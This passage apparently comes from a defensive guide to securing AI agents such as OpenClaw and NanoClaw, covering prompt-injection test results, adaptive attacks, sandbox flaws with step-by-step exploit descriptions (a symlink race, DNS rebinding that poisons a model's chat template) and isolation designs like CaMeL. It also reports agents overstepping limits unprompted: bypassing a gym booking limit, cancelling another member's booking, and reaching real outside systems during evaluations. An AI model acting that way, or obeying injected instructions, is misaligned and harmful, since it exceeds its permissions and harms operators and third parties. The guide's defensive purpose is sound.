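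Two rows use the same model, Kimi K2.5, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the surrounding program. The biggest gap between them is in lateral movement, which means using one computer to get into others on its network. One of 12 attacks succeeded in OpenClaw (8.33 percent) and eight of 12 in KimiClaw (66.67 percent). These percentages are very imprecise because there were so few cases. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, is 0.2 to 38.5 percent for OpenClaw and 34.9 to 90.1 percent for KimiClaw.

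If the two programs had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in a hundred. But with 13 categories, the chance of finding such a gap in at least one is closer to one in nine. The overall totals are better evidence, because a difference as large as 50 versus 84 successes in 205 cases would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, if the cases are independent.

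Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's framework, which they describe as more permissive and better at carrying out long sequences of steps. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show which part is responsible. KimiClaw adds a web interface, terminal access and a filter that rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, and its permissions may have differed too. Operators can learn from the result that a repackaged agent can carry a different risk even with the same model, but not which setting to change.

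The paper's conclusions also need checking against its counts. It describes QClaw as relatively well protected when executing tools, citing 17 successful attacks in 84 cases, but 17 is MaxClaw's total. QClaw's category results add up to 47. The paper also describes OpenClaw's protection against resource development and supply-chain attacks as relatively complete, because none of 29 cases succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini. Five of the same 29 succeeded with Kimi K2.5, so the protection probably came from GPT-5.4 mini rather than OpenClaw.

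Most of the paper's examples are harmful requests made directly to the agent, such as an order to install a login key for later access. A few cases hide instructions in files or code comments, but the paper gives no separate rate for them. A model can handle one kind of attack well and the other badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document. But when Anthropic tested its models as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. OpenClaw's 19.5 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hostile web page would succeed.

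### The same model with a much higher rate

Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models in March 2026. Attacks succeeded in eight scenarios (17.0 percent) with Claude Opus 4.6, 15 with Qwen3 Max, 24 with GPT-5.3 Codex, 34 with Kimi K2.5, 36 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39 (83.0 percent) with DeepSeek V3.2.

Kimi K2.5's rate in OpenClaw was therefore 72.3 percent in this study, against 24.4 percent in the April one. The studies used different cases and probably different OpenClaw versions, so both rates can be right, but comparing a rate from one study with a rate from the other can't show that one product is safer. To find the cause of a difference, a tester has to change one variable and hold the rest fixed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, based on a study of 14 models, that does this and also adapts the attacks.

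The 17 percent average defence rate in the March study's abstract is easy to misread because it covers only sandbox escapes. It comes from six models in three scenarios, which blocked three of 18 attacks. Across all 47 scenarios, the six models blocked an average of 44.7 percent.

Only one of the 47 scenarios tested indirect injection, using a file with planted instructions like those in the project report described earlier. Claude and Qwen refused the instructions with and without the researchers' extra defence, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried them out with and without the defence. One file is enough to show that these three models are vulnerable, but not to measure how often such attacks succeed.

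The extra defence inspected tool calls and required a person's approval for risky ones. It stopped eight more attack scenarios with GPT-5.3 Codex but only one more with DeepSeek. This is puzzling because DeepSeek let through many more attacks, which gave the defence more to catch. Neither this study nor the April one reports how often the agents completed ordinary work, so some setups may have looked safer because they were less useful.

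### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Both studies used fixed attacks, which testers write in advance and don't change in response to the agent. A fixed set lets testers compare versions of an agent on the same cases. An adaptive attacker studies each failure, changes the wording and tries again, as a real attacker would.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

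One method was a search in which a language model proposed variations of an attack, a program scored how close each came to the goal, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. Against a defence called Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time and the search more than 95 percent. The successful text presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task, so repeating the request didn't help. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search.

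On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while participants in a human competition together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence spend time trying to break it by hand.

The researchers deliberately gave the attackers generous computing resources, and the attacks on injection detectors used the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not have. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how hard they are to defeat. The 12 defences relied on prompts, model training, detectors or hidden checks. The researchers didn't test operating-system limits, which work differently.

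Newer defences can also do very well against fixed attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successes in 2,000 attacks on each of five models. The agents still completed 83.6 to 94.2 percent of their tasks, so they hadn't avoided attacks by doing nothing. Without the defence, attacks on the three models tested succeeded 49.8 to 85.4 percent of the time, which shows that the attacks worked. *SecureClaw* enforces a boundary around the agent, which is a promising approach, but most of the defences in the 2025 study also had a reported attack success rate of zero on fixed benchmarks before someone adapted attacks to them.

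*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) measured whether attacks could plant lasting instructions through an agent's own files or through a skill. It used a fixed set of 30 cases for each target and reported task success alongside the attack rate. The table compares OpenClaw with NemoClaw, a related agent. AGENTS.md is a file of standing instructions for the agent.

| Target and model | OpenClaw: attacks succeeded | OpenClaw: tasks completed | NemoClaw: attacks succeeded | NemoClaw: tasks completed |
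|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AGENTS.md, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| AGENTS.md, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| AGENTS.md, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Skill, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Skill, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Skill, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

NemoClaw had the lower attack rate in all six comparisons but completed fewer tasks in five of them. An operator has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the lost work. The attack rates measure how often planted instructions persisted, and some of those instructions might never lead to a harmful action.

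The latest models resist injection better than those in the 2025 and early 2026 studies, but not perfectly. According to Cross (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13 percent of indirect injections in its tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon.

Adaptive tests of whole agents are also appearing. *Conartist* (November 2026) includes a method that divides a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps and refines them using records of what the agent did. A test that stops after one exchange could miss such an attack. Even this recent work used OpenClaw 2026.3.20, which predates the 2.0 release.

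An operator can run a small adaptive test by rewriting the planted text after each failure, up to a set limit such as two days or 200 attempts. The report should state the limit, because "no success in 200 attempts by one person" is a much weaker claim than "no success".

### How many clean trials are enough

If an operator runs 60 trials and no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. A short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

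If the true success rate is p, the chance that the attack fails in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails in all 60 independent trials is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 4.9 percent, which testers call the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes in 60 trials would be less than 5 percent.

| Trials with no success | 95 percent upper bound on the true rate |
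|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, except in very small tests. Showing that a rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a success. If one attack succeeds, the same claim requires 473 trials in total, so the operator can't ignore the success and stop at 299. The operator should fix the number of trials and the rule for extending the test before testing starts.

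The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that every trial samples the same mixture of attacks. Repeating one email 299 times only shows how the agent responds to that email, and a different email could still work every time. Cases built from the same template also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The 576 attacks in *Conartist*, for example, cover 80 user tasks in 11 scenarios. A good test uses many different cases, repeats each one several times from a clean starting state, and reports the number of cases and the number of repetitions.

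Even when each attack is unlikely to succeed, repeated exposure can make at least one success likely. If each exposure has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. GPT-6 Sol's score corresponds to a failure rate of 2.87 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success passes 50 percent after 24 exposures.

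An exposure here means an attack that reaches the model, so an agent that reads 100 ordinary web pages may have had no exposures. An inbox that accepts email from anyone is riskier, because one stranger can send 100 malicious emails in an afternoon.

### Why real attacks are not independent

Suppose a tester tries 100 differently worded attacks once each, and one wording always works while the other 99 never do. The measured success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which wording works has a 1 percent chance on the first try, but after finding it, every later try with that wording will succeed.

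The competition showed a milder version of this pattern. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded. Attacks on Claude and GPT models had low overall success rates, but those that had succeeded once worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find the first successful attack against a strong model, but very few to use it again.

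Attacks can also be reused on other models and in other scenarios. Those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can install an open-source agent, test attacks on it privately, and send only the version that works, so the operator's log would show a single successful attempt.

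The simple calculation can overstate risk when attempts are not independent. For example, repeating an attack that never works adds no risk. If Claude Opus 4.5's 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, with an independent 0.5 percent chance of success each time, attacks should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13. Participants may have concentrated on certain scenarios, but the model probably also resisted some attacks reliably and others poorly.

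Failures can also happen together. Thousands of operators may run the same agent with the same model, so one new attack can work on all of them in a single day. An injection that persists in memory can keep succeeding after the first time.

For these reasons, an average success rate can understate the danger from a determined attacker. The average can be 1 percent even when the best attack works 60 percent of the time. Three other measures help show the danger: the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded, the number of attempts before the first success, and the success rate of the best attack when repeated.

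### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody has tried to manipulate them, which attack benchmarks don't measure. After the Australian gym-booking incident described earlier, the security company Aikido built an imitation of the booking site and told an OpenClaw agent to book classes. *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the test.

The imitation site had two flaws. It enforced a seven-day booking limit only in the web page, so a request sent straight to the server could bypass it. The server also let any member cancel another member's booking. The agent was not prompted to exploit any flaw, but it got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs. In two, it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking before stopping itself.

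With ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for getting around the limit is 55.5 to 99.7 percent, and for cancelling someone else's booking it is 2.5 to 55.6 percent. Getting around the limit was clearly common under these conditions, but they were unusual because all ten opening prompts directed the agent to examine the site's programming interface or server, and several mentioned the seven-day limit. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see this behaviour.

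The model was Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking turned off, on OpenClaw 2026.4.1. OpenClaw's developers had released 168 newer versions by the time the article appeared. Aikido also sampled the model's choices at 16 decision points and found that its most likely choice had an average probability of 96.38 percent. Repeating the same situation would mostly produce the same behaviour, so testing ten different websites would probably have been more informative than ten more runs on this one.

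An operator can measure such behaviour by giving the agent ordinary tasks on test copies of the services it uses. Some copies should contain a shortcut the agent isn't supposed to take, such as a limit that the server fails to enforce or someone else's file. Other copies should have no flaw, so the operator can see whether the agent still completes the task or looks for a way around the rule. The requests should sound like a real user's. The operator counts every action outside the request, even if the agent apologises or reverses it, and reports the count as a share of the runs in which the shortcut was available.

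Finding rare cases requires a much larger search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

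Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by all 481 million transcripts would give a misleading rate. The first-stage scan selected only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, based on signs of internet access, and in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The four incidents also happened in tests that asked models to attack computers, without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models. An operator who searches an agent's logs faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and should first count the runs in which the harmful action was possible.

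## Isolating the agent and limiting its access

Even strong models occasionally follow injected instructions, so an operator has to limit in advance what a successful attack can do. The *Security model* for NanoClaw, the container-based agent mentioned earlier, assumes that "prompt injection eventually succeeds" and examines what a fully compromised agent could still do. The controls in this section work the same way whether or not the model resists the attack.

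### Six controls

The table starts with the controls that protect the operator's computer and ends with those that restrict particular actions.

| Control | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate system account or machine | Reading the operator's own files and using their logged-in browser | Misuse of any account the operator connects to the agent | The operator has to copy files across |
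| Sandbox | Commands that damage the host | Damage inside the sandbox, and harm through tools that run outside it | Some programs need extra setup or don't work |
| Limited file mounts | Theft or deletion of folders the agent doesn't need | Theft or deletion of the folders it does need | New tasks may need new folders |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Long-term or wider use of a stolen key | Misuse within the key's permissions until it expires | More keys to manage and renew |
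| Outbound network allowlist | Sending data to a server the attacker chose | Sending data through a permitted service | Open web research and many software installations fail |
| Read-only tools | Changing, deleting or sending anything through those tools | Reading private data and passing it to another tool | The operator makes the changes by hand |

Removing credentials is a good first step because it often takes little effort. A program started from a terminal inherits the terminal's environment variables, so an agent's shell commands can read keys the operator set for other work. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* starts the agent in a clean environment to prevent this, but warns that the agent can still read a secret stored in the project folder.

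In Goel's test, removing secrets from the environment cut leaks from all ten runs to none, and the agent still completed every task. Filtering injected text out of repository files only cut leaks from nine runs to five. A shorter list of permitted tools stopped all four cases of unsafe behaviour, while completed tasks fell from seven to six. A difference of one run is too small to show that the shorter list made the agent less useful.

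The agent can also use a key without having it. Anthropic suggests that a proxy outside the agent's environment add the key to each request. NanoClaw does this with a credential vault on the host, and does not start the agent if the vault is unavailable. An attacker who controls the agent then has no key to steal, but can still make requests that the proxy allows.

Network allowlists have a similar weakness. NVIDIA lists GitHub among the sites an agent can reach by default under NemoClaw, its tool for running OpenClaw in a sandbox. An attacker could have the agent upload data to a repository there. A program can also give some proxies a false destination. Anthropic warns that its sandbox proxy normally relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A program can use domain fronting to name a permitted site while sending its request to another site on the same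 content delivery network. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic can detect this, but the operator then has to protect that proxy because it has access to everything the agent sends.

### A process, a container and a virtual machine

An ordinary process has all the permissions of the account that started it. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware.

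| Environment | What an attacker needs to reach the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Nothing more, for anything the account can access | None |
| Container | A kernel flaw or an unsafe setting | Missing programs and awkward file access |
| Virtual machine | A flaw in the virtualisation software or an unsafe setting | More memory, and more work to share files |

Anthropic considers the shared kernel acceptable for some uses. For stronger isolation, it recommends a virtual machine or gVisor, a layer that handles many of a container's kernel requests itself. Docker (2026) offers an intermediate option for OpenClaw, which is to run it in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine that starts with less overhead. A network proxy used with the micro-VM adds the API keys.

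A virtual machine is worth the extra memory for a personal agent that has a shell and reads email from strangers. Using one matters less for an agent without a shell, because most of the likely harm would come through the agent's connected accounts.

### How a setting can undo isolation

Sharing a host folder with the sandbox deliberately weakens its isolation. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that shared folders bypass the sandbox's file system and expose the host's files with whatever access the operator grants. OpenClaw blocks the sharing of certain system folders and common credential folders, including the one that holds SSH login keys. It also follows symbolic links (file-system entries that point to another location) before deciding whether to allow a folder.

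Even a folder with no secrets can give an attacker a way out of the container if the agent can write to it. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to change a project's build script, and the operator later runs that script on the laptop. The attacker's code then runs outside the container without having to break out of it. OpenClaw's "mirror" mode for remote sandboxes carries this risk because it copies changed files back to the operator's workspace after each command. Isolation therefore also depends on the operator reviewing changes before running anything on the host.

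The Docker control socket is much more dangerous. Any program that can reach it can tell Docker to create a container with access to the host's whole disk. OpenClaw won't share the socket with its sandboxes. But if the gateway itself runs in a container, that container needs access to the socket to create sandboxes. Anyone who takes over the gateway could then take over the host, so the container adds little protection.

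A container normally has its own localhost, but with host networking it uses the host's. A program inside the container can then connect to services on the host that accept only local connections, such as an unprotected database. OpenClaw blocks host networking. By default, it also prevents a sandbox from joining another container's network.

OpenClaw has an "elevated" mode that runs commands outside the sandbox. An operator who wants the sandbox to apply to every command should disable this mode.

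### Claw Chain

A boundary can also fail because of a bug. *Claw Chain* (2026), by the security company Cyera, describes four OpenClaw flaws that Cyera reported in April and published on 15 May, after the developers had fixed them. An attacker first needed to run code inside the OpenShell sandbox, for example through an injected prompt or a malicious plugin.

The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-44112, was a gap between checking a file path and writing to it:

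1. Code in the sandbox asks to write to a permitted path.
2. OpenClaw checks the path and finds that it leads to a permitted folder.
3. Before the write happens, the attacker's code replaces part of the path with a symbolic link to a location outside the sandbox.
4. OpenClaw follows the link and writes there.

The path's text never changed, so repeating the same check earlier or more carefully would not have helped. A safer program opens the file in a way that refuses links, then checks the file it has opened. A second flaw, CVE-2026-44113, was the same gap in file reads and let an attacker retrieve files from outside the sandbox.

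The third flaw was of a kind common in command filters. OpenClaw checked commands before the shell inserted the values of environment variables, so a command that looked safe could end up containing keys. In the fourth, OpenClaw treated a connecting program as the owner's if the program identified itself that way. A local program with a valid token could therefore take control of the gateway's configuration and scheduled tasks.

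Together the flaws let an attacker steal credentials, gain the owner's privileges and leave a backdoor on the host. Cyera recommends replacing every credential that an affected OpenClaw process could reach.

Cyera scored the write flaw 9.6 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gives 8.4 under a newer version of the scoring system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of 7 May, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-44112*. Cyera counted between 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers on the public internet, depending on the search engine. However, the two file flaws affected only installations that used OpenShell, an optional alternative to the Docker sandbox.

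The two file flaws therefore mattered most to operators who had isolated their agent, because without a sandbox, code running under the operator's account could already read and write the same files. The flaws are a reason to update sandbox software promptly and keep valuable files off the host machine, rather than to go without a sandbox.

NanoClaw's developers anticipated a related attack on the folder through which the host delivers attachments to the agent. A compromised agent could replace the folder with a link and redirect the host's next write. NanoClaw checks that the folders are real folders, not links, then creates each file in a mode that won't follow a link at the file's own path. The write could still follow a link in a parent folder, so a reviewer should test what happens if the agent replaces a folder with a link between the check and the write.

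### The NemoClaw flaw

In March 2026 NVIDIA released NemoClaw as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model behind a developer’s AI* (2026). NemoClaw puts the agent in an OpenShell sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, changing certain limits on files and processes requires recreating the sandbox.

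NemoClaw can also run the model on the operator's own hardware, using the Ollama model server. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) explains that this option created a security hole outside the sandbox. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the same machine, so a container can't reach it. NemoClaw therefore made Ollama accept connections on every network interface, but reported to the user that it was on "localhost".

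Ollama requires no password and relies on two checks to keep websites out. The first compares the site that opened the connection with the address it is contacting. The second rejects any address that isn't a recognised local name. Ollama skips the second check when it listens beyond localhost, so NemoClaw's change disabled that check.

An attacker could then use DNS rebinding, in which a web address first leads to the attacker's server and later to the victim's own computer:

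1. The operator visits the attacker's page, which uses the same port number as Ollama.
2. The attacker changes the address record so that the page's name now leads to the operator's machine.
3. The page sends another request to the same name, and the browser delivers it to Ollama.
4. The site and the address match, so Ollama's remaining check passes and the page gets full control of the model server.

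Itach and Luz used this access to change the model's chat template, which turns the agent's messages into the text the model reads, so that it added an instruction to every system prompt. The addition was invisible to OpenClaw and persisted across conversations. In their demonstration, the agent answered normally before the visit to the page and included the planted marker in its answer afterwards.

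The sandbox did not stop this because the model server was outside it. The sandbox still limited what the agent could do to the host, but not what it could do with the code repositories, messages and other services it was allowed to use. Other devices on the local network could also reach the model server without DNS rebinding.

NVIDIA patched the flaw on 25 August and rated its severity 8.1 out of 10. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected. Aviatrix, a security vendor, reports that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, and that Windows users received only warnings. Because these sources disagree about versions, operators should check which addresses their model server listens on instead of relying on the version number.

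Having Ollama listen only on the private address that containers use might keep other devices from reaching it, but Ollama would still skip the check on local names. A password-protected proxy between the agent and the model server is safer. Anyone who ran an affected version should also reinstall the model, because closing the port doesn't remove a poisoned template.

### OpenClaw's sandbox and NanoClaw's containers

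OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default, while NanoClaw runs every session in a container and has no setting for running on the host. The default matters a great deal because many users never change it, but the two tools are more evenly matched in other respects.

| | OpenClaw with its Docker sandbox on | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What runs inside | Commands, file tools and, optionally, a browser | The whole agent |
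| What stays outside | The gateway | A smaller host program and the credential vault |
| Containers | One per agent by default | One per session |
| Network access from the container | None by default | Open by default |
| Host folders | A separate workspace by default | The group's workspace, plus folders on an allowlist |

OpenClaw's sandbox has the stricter network setting because only the tools run inside it, and the gateway outside can still contact the model and send messages. NanoClaw's container holds the whole agent, which needs a connection to its model. According to NanoClaw, operators can turn on a lockdown that routes all of the container's traffic through the credential proxy. NanoClaw does not start an agent if it can't establish the lockdown. The lockdown is off by default because it breaks tools that can't use a proxy.

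OpenClaw has three sandbox modes. The middle one runs group chats and other secondary sessions in containers but leaves the operator's main conversation on the host. Strangers don't write in that conversation, but their text can still reach it through email, which the operator is likely to ask the agent to summarize there. An agent that reads outside content therefore needs the mode that sandboxes every session.

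Cohen (2026), in *Don't trust AI agents*, argues for NanoClaw, which Cohen created. The article is right that permission checks inside an agent are no substitute for a boundary enforced by the operating system, but some of its other points are too strong or out of date. Cohen wrote in February that OpenClaw's sandboxed agents all shared one container, but OpenClaw's documentation from May lists one container per agent as the default. Cohen also claims that an agent can't escape its container whatever the configuration, but a kernel flaw could let it escape. Although Cohen wrote that nothing an agent does can outlast its container, a compromised agent can write instructions into its memory for later sessions, according to NanoClaw's own security documentation.

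Docker (2026) announced in March that NanoClaw agents could run in its micro-VMs. By October, NanoClaw's documentation stated that the tool had no micro-VM option. Anyone who chose NanoClaw for that feature should check whether it still works.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Isolation limits the actions available to a manipulated agent. Another approach prevents outside text from determining which of those actions the agent takes. Willison proposed an early version in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, which turned the idea into a system with enforceable rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) briefly explains how CaMeL works.

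Suppose a user asks a CaMeL agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and email the total to an accountant:

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: search the mailbox, extract the total, look up the accountant's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the invoice as a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
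3. The reading model receives the invoice and returns the total.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter compares those labels with a security policy.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the reading model might follow it, but the model can only return text. The program has no step for forwarding the mailbox, and nothing in the invoice can add one. The attacker could still make the model return the wrong total. A policy can prevent some misuse of the values the model returns, for example by blocking mail to an address that came from an untrusted message.

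Outside text can also influence a choice that the plan already contains. If the program pays invoices under £100 and asks about larger ones, a false total could make it pay a larger invoice without asking. Policy writers therefore need to consider the worst branch of each plan as well as the usual one.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that several CaMeL agents can be insecure when they work together. They connected a coordinating agent to one that read a database and another that sent notifications, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

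The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent therefore made the planted instruction part of its plan and emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved more generally that if agents can read untrusted data and include it in instructions to one another, some user request will let that data determine an agent's plan.

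The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One part holds the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other holds data that the receiving agent's planner can't see. The evaluation used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, with 949 attacks for each model and setup.

| Model | Attacks succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
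|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The results for the first two models are the most informative. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these tests can't measure what CaMeL adds to it. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might do better. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence than the zeros in the results, because every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used the route that multi-CaMeL closes.

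On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but this overstates its performance on these multi-agent tasks.

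The loss occurs partly because the planner has to write its program before seeing any data. It needs the exact form of each tool's output in advance, and it can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the next step depends on the email's contents. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026).

### Forged data and other designs

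An agent that separates instructions from data can still be misled by false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe attacks that forge trusted information instead of giving the agent instructions. For example, an attacker can write an email whose body imitates the start of a second email, apparently from Alice. The mail program treats it as one message, but the model may see two and accept the second as genuine. If the user then asks the agent to do what Alice requested, the agent carries out the task using details the attacker supplied.

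In tests on six models, forged structure in JSON, a common data format, misled the models in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attempts. Against several agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50 percent. An agent can avoid some of these mistakes if ordinary code, rather than a model, reads the sender's address and passes it along separately from the message body.

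*CARI* (2026) lists two related designs, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, that attach security labels to data as CaMeL does. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), DRIFT has a model plan a sequence of steps and then check whether each action follows the plan. Progent has a model write rules that ordinary code enforces, though the model can update them during the task. A reviewer should find out whether the model that checks actions against the plan or updates the rules reads outside text, because an attacker may be able to use that text to influence the check.

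*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make CaMeL's programs hard to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* adds formal verification of plans, which could help with this problem.

### A hardened email, web and shell assistant

The laptop assistant from the threat model had twelve paths from a stranger's text to a harmful action. An operator can restrict it by starting with the configuration in OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines*, which keeps the gateway on localhost, requires a token, and disables the shell, the file tools and elevated mode. The operator then restores only the access each job needs.

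A single agent with email, web and shell access would still have too many attack paths, so this configuration divides the work among three agents. Each has its own gateway and virtual machine, and none shares folders with the laptop.

| Agent | What it can do | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Search and read mail, save drafts and archive messages | No web tool or shell; a separate program holds the mailbox credential |
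| Research | Fetch web pages | No mailbox, private files or shell |
| Shell | Run commands on a copy of one project | Every command runs in a container with no network or credentials |

The program that holds the mailbox credential runs outside the mail agent's virtual machine and accepts only the four operations listed. This restriction is needed because a mail service may not offer a permission that allows writing drafts but not sending them. The operator checks the recipient and reads the full text of each draft, then sends it from their usual mail program.

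A firewall outside the mail agent's machine permits connections only to that program, the model provider and Telegram. The agent can message only the operator, and it can't edit its memory or instruction files. Each batch of mail gets a new session.

The operator also has to be careful when moving text between agents. If the operator pasted a web page from the research agent into the mail agent's chat, a stranger's text would arrive as the operator's request, which was the mistake in the multi-agent CaMeL test.

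### Testing it with a malicious email

In this test, a stranger sends an invoice with hidden instructions telling the model to take all six harmful actions from the original inventory and to save the instructions for later. The test assumes that the model obeys completely.

| Hidden instruction | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Forward private mail to the stranger | The agent can't send mail | A draft that the operator might send |
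| Write to contacts about new bank details | The agent can't send mail | A convincing draft |
| Erase messages | The agent can only archive them | Mail missing from the inbox until someone looks for it |
| Put an account number in a requested web address | There is no web tool, and the firewall blocks the stranger's site | A link containing the number in the Telegram reply |
| Upload files with the shell | There is no shell, and the machine holds no private files | Nothing on the laptop for this agent to upload |
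| Delete files with the shell | As above | Nothing on the laptop for this agent to delete |
| Save the instructions in memory | The memory files are read-only | Influence over the rest of this session |

The original six email paths no longer lead to the intended harm without the operator's help. The six web paths are also closed because the research agent can't access the mailbox or a shell. The agent could still reveal anything the operator types in requests to it, so those requests shouldn't contain private information.

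The operator should test the limits by calling the tools directly, rather than relying on the model to follow instructions in a test email. The operator should try to send a message, contact an unlisted site and change a memory file from inside the mail agent's machine. Each attempt should fail, while permitted operations should still work.

### Harm through permitted channels

NanoClaw's developers acknowledge that, even with isolation, "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated." The most serious example in this configuration is a false statement in the summary the operator requested. The invoice could make the agent report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the operator might then pay the stranger. This attack uses only the access the agent needs to read mail and answer questions. A sandbox can't prevent that loss, but the operator can, by checking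 new payment details by telephone with a number from an earlier invoice.

A draft can be harmful even when it goes to the right person. If the stranger asks an ordinary question, the agent might write a reply that includes a private detail from another email. The operator sees the expected recipient and may not notice the detail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* similarly points out that a sandbox can't distinguish such a message from legitimate mail once the agent is allowed to send email.

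Messaging services often fetch a preview of a linked page, so the Telegram link could send the account number in its address to the stranger's server without the operator clicking anything. Turning off previews for the agent's messages prevents this, and a filter that removes links would also prevent an accidental click.

Archiving causes less damage than deletion, but it could hide a bank's fraud warning for a day. The operator can reduce this risk by making the mail program that holds the credential block archiving of messages from the bank, or by removing the archive operation.

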